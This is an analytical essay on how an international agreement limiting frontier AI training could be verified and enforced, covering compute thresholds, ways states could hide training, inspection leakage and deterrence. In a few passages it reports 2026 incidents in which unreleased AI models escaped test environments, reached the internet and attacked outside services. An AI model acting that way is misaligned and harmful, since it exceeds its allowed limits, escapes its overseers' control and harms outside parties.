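Satellites are most useful for finding large data centres, which give themselves away by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared what sites of different sizes would look like:

| Size in H100s | Power | Visible cooling | Comparable data centres worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on such a small building | 335 to 1,325 above this power |
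| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | None that stands out; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 above this power |

According to a single public analysis, satellites can reliably find sites of about 10,000 H100s or more if nobody has tried to hide them. Intelligence agencies may well do better. Searching electricity records has a similar limit. A site drawing 10 megawatts stands out, but millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as a site with 100 chips. Such a search would also usually need help from electricity companies, and Chinese companies are unlikely to help American intelligence.

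An owner who wants to hide a site can do much more, such as building it underground. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that some methods of detecting underground construction may not, on their own, show whether the site is a data centre. They estimate that 100,000 H100s would need about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the largest naval nuclear reactors, so a government could power a secret site without connecting it to the grid. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide that many chips, but they cannot rule it out.

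Investigators may find sites that satellites miss by comparing chip sales with building permits, company accounts and orders for cooling equipment. This can identify an owner without showing where the chips are. Epoch's search for large sites, for example, located the buildings housing only 15 per cent of the chips. The method is also less useful for small sites, which need fewer suppliers and attract less attention.

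Evidence could also come from people, since a secret data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. Scher and Thiergart think that spies, whistleblowers and interviews could contribute to verification within a year. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple to set up, but the programmes' success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A government that broke the agreement could choose a small group of trusted staff and threaten anyone who spoke. Interviewers could look for contradictions between accounts, though nobody knows how convincingly well-prepared staff could lie.

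In the worked example, a 32,000-chip site built in the open would be large enough for satellites to find. A government would be more likely to escape notice if it hid the site or split the work among several smaller ones. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if the United States and China want an agreement before the technical tools are ready.

### How progress weakens a fixed limit

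Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Epoch AI measures this by comparing the abilities of leading models with the compute used to train them, then estimating statistically how much of the improvement came from more compute and how much from better software. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) used this method and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year.

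If that rate continued, the 10²⁶-operation model in the example would become much easier to make, even if chips did not improve at all:

| Years later | Operations needed | Chips for 90 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 | 1.3 MW |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 | 0.2 MW |

After about eight months, the site would fall below 10,000 chips, the smallest size that satellites can reliably find. After two years, its cooling would resemble a supermarket's. Inspectors would also have to check more of the known chips. Finding a run that needs 1/36 as many operations takes about 36 times as many inspections, so Shavit's figure of 6,000 chips inspected a year would rise to more than 200,000.

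The rate is uncertain, and the number of chips needed depends heavily on it. The threefold yearly gain in the MIRI draft would cut that number to about 3,600 after two years, while the tenfold gain that IFP considers possible would cut it to about 320. Under all three estimates, satellites might miss the site.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations would therefore have allowed them. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that people outside the company generally overestimated its training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

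backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. The AI Futures Project's plan, for example, assumes that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to make use of published research. The post adds that, according to McCandlish, Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, so the company has not simply moved the work there. In a reply, another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more. McCandlish also thinks that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. His company's figures show what a very skilled developer can do with 10²⁶ operations, and a secret project with less experience would probably need more.

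### Other ways past a limit on compute

A company could divide a training run among several sites. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would be much harder to find than one with 32,000, though sending data between them would slow the training. A limit therefore has to apply to all the operations used to train a model, wherever they take place. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) cites research suggesting that monitors could detect a divided run if they could tell at each site whether the chips were training a model. That would help with known sites, including those of cloud companies that rent out chips. Shavit suggests inspectors treat all the chips in the world as a single stock, so that companies cannot evade the limit by each contributing a few.

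Later training creates a different gap, because a developer can improve an open-weight model with far fewer operations than it would take to train the same model from scratch. The rule could also count the operations used to train the original model, but then anyone who adapted a large open-weight model, even slightly, might exceed the limit. A separate, lower limit on later training, like the one in the MIRI draft, avoids this problem but is harder to check. The disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect was a form of later training.

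Models can also gain ability by computing for longer when they answer. These operations do not count toward a limit on training. If a company used a permitted model to work on a problem for weeks, the power meter would correctly show that no training was taking place. To close this gap, governments would need to limit or monitor the use of models too, including use by paying customers.

Finally, a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model acquires some of the stronger model's abilities without all the computation that produced them, so the number of operations used to train it understates what it can do. Inspectors could find the copied answers in the training data of a declared run. If the run was secret, they would have only the finished model and would have to infer from its behaviour where its abilities came from.

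### Lower limits and other measures

Governments could lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. McCandlish said that Anthropic had supported 10²⁶ operations as a starting point for regulation in California, but since June 2026 had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He added that rules relying on the higher number alone had not covered an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. In that incident, according to IFP, unreleased OpenAI models escaped from their test environment and attacked outside services.

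A limit of 10²⁵ would cover more of the models that matter, but a company could reach it in 90 days with about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts. An operation that small is already too small for satellites to find reliably. If the limit then fell sixfold a year to keep pace with gains in efficiency, it would soon apply to many more companies and require many more inspections. Baker and colleagues doubt that any system could indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think monitoring should instead focus on the most advanced models, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others can build equally capable ones.

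Another option is to measure the model directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first large training run, and a lower loss means better predictions. A more efficient method would lower the loss without using more operations, so a limit on loss would not become outdated in the way a limit on operations would. But Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of training, which teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could stop at the permitted loss and keep improving the model afterwards.

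*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes instead to limit the share of a company's computing that goes into making models more capable. The company would log every job, with the chips, users, data and code involved. It would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. In the paper's example, research on capabilities falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute, while serving customers rises to 51 per cent. This approach would count experiments and the use of models in research, both of which a limit on single training runs can miss.

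Dean and Larsen acknowledge that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, for example by labelling capability research as safety work or running it on computers outside the audit. They think additional measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. For a company with 500,000 chips, that would still be 30,000 chips, almost enough for the worked example. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes how compute is divided, the share of AI research that AI performs, and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data to check the figures.

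McCandlish argues that regulators should consider a model's abilities and the speed of AI research as well as the size of a training run. A sensible rule would probably set a low compute limit to identify the projects that need attention, and then require regulators to examine what those projects produce. This approach would have the same weaknesses as safety tests, and monitors would need to see far more of a company's work than they would if they only counted its chips. They would still have to search for undeclared data centres, because a company that hides its chips will not submit its models for testing or its logs for audit.

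## What inspection gives away, and how much certainty is enough

An American inspector who counts the chips in a Chinese data centre may also see how the operator connects them, how often they fail and which ones the Chinese military uses. A Chinese inspector at an American laboratory might learn how the company trains its best models. Either government could therefore refuse an inspection even if it was keeping the agreement, and the other would struggle to tell that refusal from an attempt to hide a breach.

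### Why an honest state may refuse inspectors

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the information that monitoring gives away. They model two states, one of which might arm in secret while the other monitors it. Monitoring has to be good enough to deter cheating. But if it reveals too much, the monitoring state will gain more by using what it has learned to attack or build up its own arms than by keeping the deal. The other state can foresee this and will refuse inspections.

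Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, cheating does not pay if:

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pW* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that monitors detect it if it has not yet succeeded. The cheater loses the benefits of the deal, *S*, whether the programme succeeds or is detected. *W* is the gain from success and *k* is the cost of trying.

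Suppose *p* is 0.1, *S* is 10 and *k* is 1. Monitors then need a 44 per cent chance of detecting the programme if success is worth 60, and an 89 per cent chance if it is worth 100. A state that could safely allow only enough inspection for a 70 per cent chance of detection would accept the first deal but not the second. This makes AI agreements harder to reach, because a government that expects superintelligence to bring a lasting lead will put a very high value on success.

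Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, so a thorough inspection would have shown how to reach him. He had good reason to worry, since the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Senior American officials took his obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

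A state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down. China might similarly worry that inspectors would learn how much of its computing depends on foreign chips, and therefore how badly further export controls would hurt it.

During the Cold War the United States favoured inspections more than the Soviet Union did, because American society was more open and had less left to reveal. AI may partly reverse these positions, since American laboratories keep their models private and probably have more technical secrets to lose than Chinese ones.

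### Missiles, microbes and data centres

The problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and if the technology is also highly integrated, a close look will reveal a lot about other military and civilian activities that use it.

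Vaynman and Volpe rated 24 military technologies. The table gives four of their ratings and adds data centres, which they did not rate.

| Technology | Easy to distinguish? | Widely used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles since about 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear technology | No | No | Intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that states checked through their own intelligence |
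| Biotechnology since 1953 | No | Yes | A ban without effective verification |
| AI data centres | Partly | Yes | No agreement yet |

Vaynman and Volpe call the combination in the biotechnology row a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect AI to end up there. They were referring to military AI systems, whose purpose may be apparent only from their code. Their study excluded components such as processors, though they thought most of the excluded technologies would also fall into this zone.

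An agreement on training could avoid part of this difficulty. If it covers every large training run, whatever its purpose, inspectors need to establish only the run's size, not whether it is military. That should make a data centre easier to judge than a fermenter. Civilian and military uses are still highly integrated in data centres, because the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. Data centres therefore seem closer to warships than to biotechnology for now, but they will become more like biotechnology if efficient training lets an important run fit into an ordinary server room.

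A technology's rating can also improve. In 1964 an attempt to freeze the number of ballistic missiles failed, partly because Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles were in underground silos, space rockets had grown larger, and Washington had stopped demanding inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this mainly to the visible difference between the two kinds of rocket, while Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. If visible differences matter that much, Washington and Beijing could create one by keeping secret military computing in separate buildings, too small for a forbidden run. Both would have to pay for the extra buildings and accept a limit on their size.

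### Daley's feedback loop

Daley applies this reasoning to his test case, the ban on undeclared training runs above a threshold. Each country's law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments would receive a narrow selection of these records and compare them with chip inventories and other evidence. If the records did not match the evidence, the secretariat could ask for access to the site. Daley assumes, without trying to prove it, that each government wants early warning of the other's progress more than it wants to surprise the other.

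Even if the secretariat received only a short signed statement each month about the runs at each site, a year of statements would show how often a laboratory starts a large experiment. An analyst who combined them with satellite pictures, job advertisements and chip purchases might work out when the laboratory's next model was due. Beijing would also have to consider what better AI could extract from the same stored data in five years, so it might decide to send less.

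Washington would then be less certain that China was complying. Opponents of the agreement in Congress or the intelligence agencies could cite that doubt to demand more access, which would strengthen Beijing's original fear of spying. Daley argues that AI speeds up this cycle because the same analysis that detects more violations also uncovers more secrets. Better monitoring could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

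Research on monitoring gives this argument some support. A probe on a chip's power cables can help show whether the chip is training a model. But *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites a 2022 experiment in which the magnetic field around such cables revealed the structure of the neural network, so inspecting the cables could also expose a company's secrets.

The power-meter study by Kimpson and colleagues shows that greater certainty can require a company to reveal more of its secrets. Inspectors could rule out most hidden work only if they reran the declared work and read the actual numbers that went into it, including the company's data and weights. They would also have to know how fast each chip was running, which, according to the study, no verifier can yet establish.

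### Whether privacy technology can break the loop

Daley's main remedy is "filterability". The designers of a monitoring system would separate the answer about compliance from everything else, measure what leaks under repeated questioning, and let the inspected country check what the inspectors collected and kept.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, is a good precedent. The United States at first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet visits to its own most sensitive factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials instead devised a sensor for a single Soviet missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Inspectors also needed to tell the banned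 SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), they did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads with a detector.

The sensor was only part of the reason for the treaty. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were resisting inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. The sensor would have achieved much less if the Politburo had still believed that inspections endangered the country.

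For AI, the narrow question might be whether any run at a site exceeded 10²⁶ operations. A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show this without revealing the data or the weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that cover each step of training, but presents light retraining as the natural starting point because most of the model stays fixed and only a small added part changes. A frontier training run, in which every weight changes, is the hardest case.

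*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes equipment that engineers could add quickly to existing data centres. The two countries would repeat samples of the work, compare their results and physically guard the equipment, rather than rely on a chip that both trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated calculations "if and when they become viable".

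Another approach keeps the software secret and publishes only a verdict on it. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), one sealed computer builds a program from a company's confidential code and another runs agreed tests on it. The verdict is reliable only if the building and testing tools are trustworthy. It also covers only the tests the company chose to present, so a government would have to specify in advance the tests it required.

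Opinions differ on how much such tools can achieve. Harack (2026) thinks in *AI Verification* that they could make AI governance credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry's own work is unlikely to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but notes that it does not show a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state.

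It may be impossible to show that an inspection leaks nothing. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that testing a system with attacks can disprove a claim of privacy but cannot prove it, because a stronger attack than those tried may exist. The inspected country would have to accept some doubt about leaks, much as the inspecting country accepts some doubt about cheating. Even a perfect proof that a training run stayed below the limit would reveal that the run took place, and a year of such proofs would reveal the laboratory's schedule.

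Privacy technology also works only at sites that inspectors know about. A cryptographic proof from a declared data centre does not rule out a large hidden one, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave that possibility open. Searching suspicious buildings is the obvious remedy, but it is the kind of access that states fear most.

Better privacy technology would therefore slow the loop, as Daley himself expects, and might slow it enough at declared sites to allow an agreement. A neutral inspectorate might also help, since Coe and Vaynman note that a third party could in principle see everything and report only whether a state was complying. But both governments would have to believe that the inspectorate was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors would make that harder to believe.

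### Three inspections or seven

However good the tools, the two governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. American and Soviet negotiators faced this question in 1963, when they discussed how many visits a year were needed to check suspicious tremors under a complete ban on nuclear tests. In January the Soviet Union offered three. The United States wanted 10 to 12, then 10, and within weeks seven, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. Better seismology is unlikely to explain the whole drop in so short a time. President Kennedy's own officials disagreed about the number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

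The two sides never agreed on a figure. On 15 July, Nikita Khrushchev withdrew his offer and said he would allow no inspections. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, reported telling him that the United States and Britain would accept a narrower ban without inspection as a first step, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The resulting treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could monitor from outside. Underground tests continued and became routine, according to the National Security Archive. An AI agreement could likewise be limited to sites that satellites can find, but development might then move to smaller sites.

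Daley's view that governments settle such questions politically comes from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. In the debate over a nuclear test ban, one question was whether a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed this would be easy and argued that even a small chance of success made the ban unacceptable. Supporters stressed how difficult the digging would be and how much a cheater would lose if caught. Both sides had technical arguments. Daley expects the same dispute over hidden data centres and divided training runs, and he warns of "killer amendments masquerading as engineering requirements".

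Coe and Vaynman put less weight on domestic politics. In their view, politicians disagree over verification because inspections intrusive enough to satisfy one country's hawks are too dangerous for the other country. If so, better privacy tools should also reduce the domestic disagreement. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* adds that both sides must first be open to a deal, because a government that does not want one can find fault with any verification system.

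The Biological Weapons Convention shows how a verification plan can fail both because it reveals too much and because it provides too little certainty. The convention, opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent more than six years on a protocol that would have added one. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not reliably catch cheats and that it would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. More visits might have made cheating easier to catch, but they would have put more secrets at risk. Export controls were also in dispute, as they would be between Washington and Beijing.

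Some treaties on dangerous weapons have weak verification provisions. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored the provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The Biological Weapons Convention received 18.82, while START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, received 58.69, a large gap even though the scores depend on weights the researchers chose. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, but the paper found that politics explained the exceptions better than danger did. Agreements between Washington and Moscow scored well because both governments had the means and the motive to insist on checks. That is mildly encouraging for an agreement between the United States and China, although China has much less compute and may not see the bargain as equal.

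The certainty a government needs also depends on how long it would have to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in which both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. At the start, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. After two years, it would need less than six months because it would have many more chips. The leader would therefore have to detect a breach much sooner. In Gan's example, monitoring becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about 19 months. The inputs are illustrative, and the cost of monitoring excludes the secrets that inspection gives away. Including them would presumably shorten that period.

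### False alarms

Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. Suppose the secretariat checks 200 data centres every month, and each check has a 0.5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. That makes an average of 200 × 12 × 0.005 = 12 false alarms a year, or 60 in five years. Suppose also that one real breach occurs in that time and monitors have an 80 per cent chance of catching it. On average they would receive 0.8 real alarms along with the 60 false ones, so about one alarm in 76 would be real.

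A government that treated every alarm as a breach would nearly always be wrong. Coe and Vaynman note that frequent false alarms make a deal harder to sustain, because a state that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. But a government that ignored the alarms would also miss a real breach.

The chance of finding a breach therefore depends heavily on the number of follow-up visits. If inspectors detected the breach, they would typically have 13 alarms that year, 12 of them false. With three visits to randomly chosen sites, the chance of both detecting the breach and visiting the right site would be 18 per cent. With seven visits it would be 43 per cent. Visiting all 13 sites would raise it to 80 per cent, but the host would have exposed its secrets for nothing at 12 of them. False alarms also increase with the number of sites monitored. There would be about 80 a year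 if monitors had to cover 1,325 data centres, the upper estimate of how many in the world draw more than 10 megawatts.

Following up in stages would make more sense. The secretariat could begin with a confidential question to the operator and a second check that used different evidence, such as network records instead of power readings. If this check wrongly confirmed 5 per cent of false alarms and correctly confirmed 90 per cent of real ones, three false alarms and 0.72 real ones would remain after five years. About one in five would be real, which is a much better reason to send inspectors. However, the overall chance of catching the breach would fall from 80 to 72 per cent. The two checks must also fail for different reasons, because a decoy that worked against one power meter would probably work against another.

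The more traces a violation leaves, the more of them monitors can miss and still detect it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* makes this point about software that would search a model's inputs and outputs for forbidden uses. If a violation took 500 separate requests and the software had only a 1 per cent chance of catching each one, it would still have a 99 per cent chance of catching at least one. The designers could therefore set it to raise an alarm only when the evidence was very strong, though this would not work for a violation that left a single trace.

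### Testing the methods before negotiating

These calculations depend on error rates that nobody has measured in a working data centre under inspection by a rival. If negotiators had to guess them, each side could choose the figures that suited its position. Daley also proposes having experts attack the monitoring system under conditions both sides agreed in advance, and having independent teams repeat the tests. The experts would publish their conclusions and the remaining uncertainty but keep the details of successful attacks secret, to avoid teaching anyone how to cheat. Both governments would have to trust the panel that held those details.

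Scientists did something similar for nuclear tests. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, in which seismologists from both Cold War blocs worked out how countries could pool their measurements. They tried out the system in large international exercises in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Diplomats based the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty partly on this work. Political obstacles remained despite the technical success, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.

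Two decades would be far too long for AI, since the chips and training methods would have changed many times. Daley proposes short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially or separately in each country. Government agencies, laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists would measure what each tool detects, what it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. They could run the tests on a small cluster doing harmless work. One team would try to hide a training run, and another would try to steal the operator's secrets through the monitoring equipment.

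## What would make each side keep an agreement

Suppose trials of this kind showed that monitors would discover half of all secret training runs in time to stop them. Whether half is enough depends on how much a government could gain by cheating and how much it would lose if caught.

### When cheating does not pay

A simpler condition than Coe and Vaynman's shows what a penalty can do. Call the gain from undetected cheating *G* and the loss from timely detection *L*, both measured against what the government would have if it complied. Let *p* be the chance that monitors detect the cheating in time. On average, cheating brings (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*, and compliance brings zero because it is the baseline. A government that compares the two will comply if:

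*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

| Gain from cheating | Loss if caught in time | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 30 | 25% |
| 100 | 30 | 77% |

Monitoring that catches half of all cheating would be good enough only in the second case. A heavier penalty can make up for mediocre monitoring, but a tenfold increase in the gain from cheating more than cancels the effect of that penalty.

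If both governments believe that the leader will win everything, they are in the third case. This belief usually rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, the fundamental question is whether fully automating this work would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A government that expected a decisive lead would also worry less about sanctions, because it would expect to dominate the world economy. Mistrust makes cheating more attractive still, because if Beijing suspects that an American laboratory is cheating, it will expect compliance to leave China far behind.

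The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes this winner-takes-all view as dominant among Washington's policymakers and think tanks. One reason to doubt it, given in AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, is that a tenfold increase in computing power improves a model's performance much less than tenfold. Leads have also lasted only months so far, though that might change once AI can do all the research itself.

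The condition assumes that the penalty is certain. If Beijing saw only an even chance that Washington would impose a penalty of 30, the penalty would count as 15, and the required chance of detection would rise from 25 to 40 per cent in the second case and from 77 to 87 per cent in the third. False alarms also raise the requirement. If a state that complied still ran a 10 per cent risk of a penalty of 30, the second case would require a 33 per cent chance of detection instead of 25.

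The two governments would also have different gains and losses, and the agreement would last only if both found compliance worthwhile. A company might cheat without telling its government, in which case the company's own gain and loss would matter. Nobody can measure any of these quantities well, so the condition is most useful for showing whether a proposed policy would change the gain from cheating, the penalty or the chance of detection.

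### An accident in someone else's laboratory

Cheating is less attractive if the secret project might go badly wrong. Goldstein and Salib (2026) report in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that in 2026 several unreleased models escaped closed environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The Hugging Face incident was one such case. Another OpenAI model's intrusion in Australia and Mythos 5's conduct in the British test also affected outsiders.

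None of these incidents is known to have harmed China, but Beijing has reason to worry that a future one could. A model that escapes in California can reach a Chinese electricity company as easily as an American one. A dangerous new AI capability will probably appear first in an American laboratory, which Chinese officials cannot enter.

A country's own secret projects also carry this danger, and they would probably be riskier than open ones because fewer people could check their safety. Suppose a secret project is worth 100 to the cheating country but has a one in ten chance of causing an accident that does it 500 in harm. The expected gain falls to 50, and with a penalty of 30, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating drops from 77 to 63 per cent.

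Several American writers think this shared danger could support an agreement between governments that do not trust each other. The Center for American Progress bases its case for talks on "mutual self-interest", and *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. An opinion article in Townhall (2026) says that a threat from a Chinese company is also a threat to Beijing. It reports that many officials understood this even as they complained about export controls.

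Neither government has shown much fear of AI in public. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing's AI priorities come mainly from the risk of falling further behind the United States, and much less from the risk that terrorists or criminals will use dangerous models. A shared danger makes cheating less attractive only if leaders believe the danger is real, and the incidents of 2026 do not seem to have persuaded either president.

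### Goldstein and Salib's threat

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat could cover trade in general, but American power is greatest over chips and the machines that make them. In March 2025, they had called collaboration the rational American response to China's progress in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*.

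Good evidence supports the first half of the argument. Forlini reports that the calls for a slowdown have come across in China as an American attempt to stay ahead. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, China believes it can close the gap with the United States, which a freeze would prevent. In a July speech quoted in a Jewish World Review column, Xi called for AI to remain under human control but also opposed "overstretching the national security concept". The column suggests that Chinese officials, after years of blacklists and export controls, fear that Washington will use AI safety in the same way.

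As long as China can hope to catch up in AI, it has little reason to accept a slowdown. If Washington could convincingly threaten to cut off most of China's foreign chips, China might end up further behind without a deal than with one. Washington could later threaten the same cutoff as a penalty for cheating.

The threat would work only if Beijing believed that Washington would carry it out if China refused and refrain if China complied. Even then, a freeze would leave China in second place, and a China that joined only under pressure would have a strong reason to break the agreement once it could make enough chips itself. A common ceiling might last longer than a freeze, because Chinese companies could catch up to the ceiling while American companies waited. But Washington would be giving up its lead, which would be hard to defend in Congress.

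China can also make threats. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* argues that Beijing learned from the trade talks of Trump's first term. It has since reduced its dependence on the American market and shown that it will withhold critical minerals and magnets. *Will Donald Trump’s China squeeze for summit leverage actually work?* (Yang 2026) reports that analysts warned in July 2026 that new technology curbs and tariffs could sour the coming summit. The pressure did not stop the September and November meetings, but it did not produce a limit on AI either.

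*How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul 2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over ten years. Chinese officials may therefore doubt that an American president would carry out such a broad threat. A threat limited to chips would cost less to carry out and be easier to believe.

### Would China cheat?

Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank in Virginia, and Michael Hochberg, a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies, oppose any such deal. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. China is behind in both models and chips, so it would benefit if everyone else slowed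 down while it sped up. Dodge and Hochberg compare the violations they expect from China with Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements.

A treaty violation would be less likely to be detected in China than in the United States, unless inspectors made up the difference. An American company that broke a treaty would risk lawsuits, press investigations and employees who talk to Congress. A Chinese company acting on its government's orders would face much less of this. This is an argument for demanding more verification in China, and for rejecting an agreement if Beijing refuses it.

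Dodge and Hochberg's account of Versailles supports a different conclusion from the one they draw. A penalty that Germany expected to suffer might have kept it to the treaty, but better inspectors would not have helped, because the other powers already knew about the violations and lacked the will to punish them. If the loss from being caught is zero, the condition can hold only if detection is certain.

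Dodge and Hochberg also say that China strongly prefers arms control for AI. That claim was more plausible when they published it in July 2026 than after September, when Beijing dismissed the calls for a slowdown. China does promote international bodies such as its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, but these would not limit training.

They want Washington instead to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent while American companies move as fast as possible. This would require much of the same tracking as a treaty. They describe how restricted chips allegedly passed through Singapore under false paperwork, and how at least 11 Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. If governments cannot track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also struggle to keep those chips from China. But leaky export controls still slow China somewhat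 without slowing the United States, whereas an agreement that China evades might slow only the United States.

How much that would matter depends on what China could do with the time. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down misjudge Beijing's capabilities. China has a small share of the world's AI compute, so it would have to take the chips for a secret project from other uses. But it has more than enough chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than that.

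### Talk, but don't sign

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes dialogue but opposes binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, gives two historical warnings. Five powers limited their battleships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without restriction, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that an AI agreement would be prone to both kinds of failure, because AI has no equivalent of a ship's tonnage and a compliant research programme looks the same as one that cheats.

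The danger of open withdrawal depends on how quickly the other side can recover. Japan had to give two years' notice, but a battleship took longer than that to build. An AI agreement could let companies keep all their data centres and restrict only what the chips do, as Dean and Larsen propose. If China withdrew from such an agreement, American companies could within weeks move their chips back to developing new models. They would have lost some research time but no factories or equipment.

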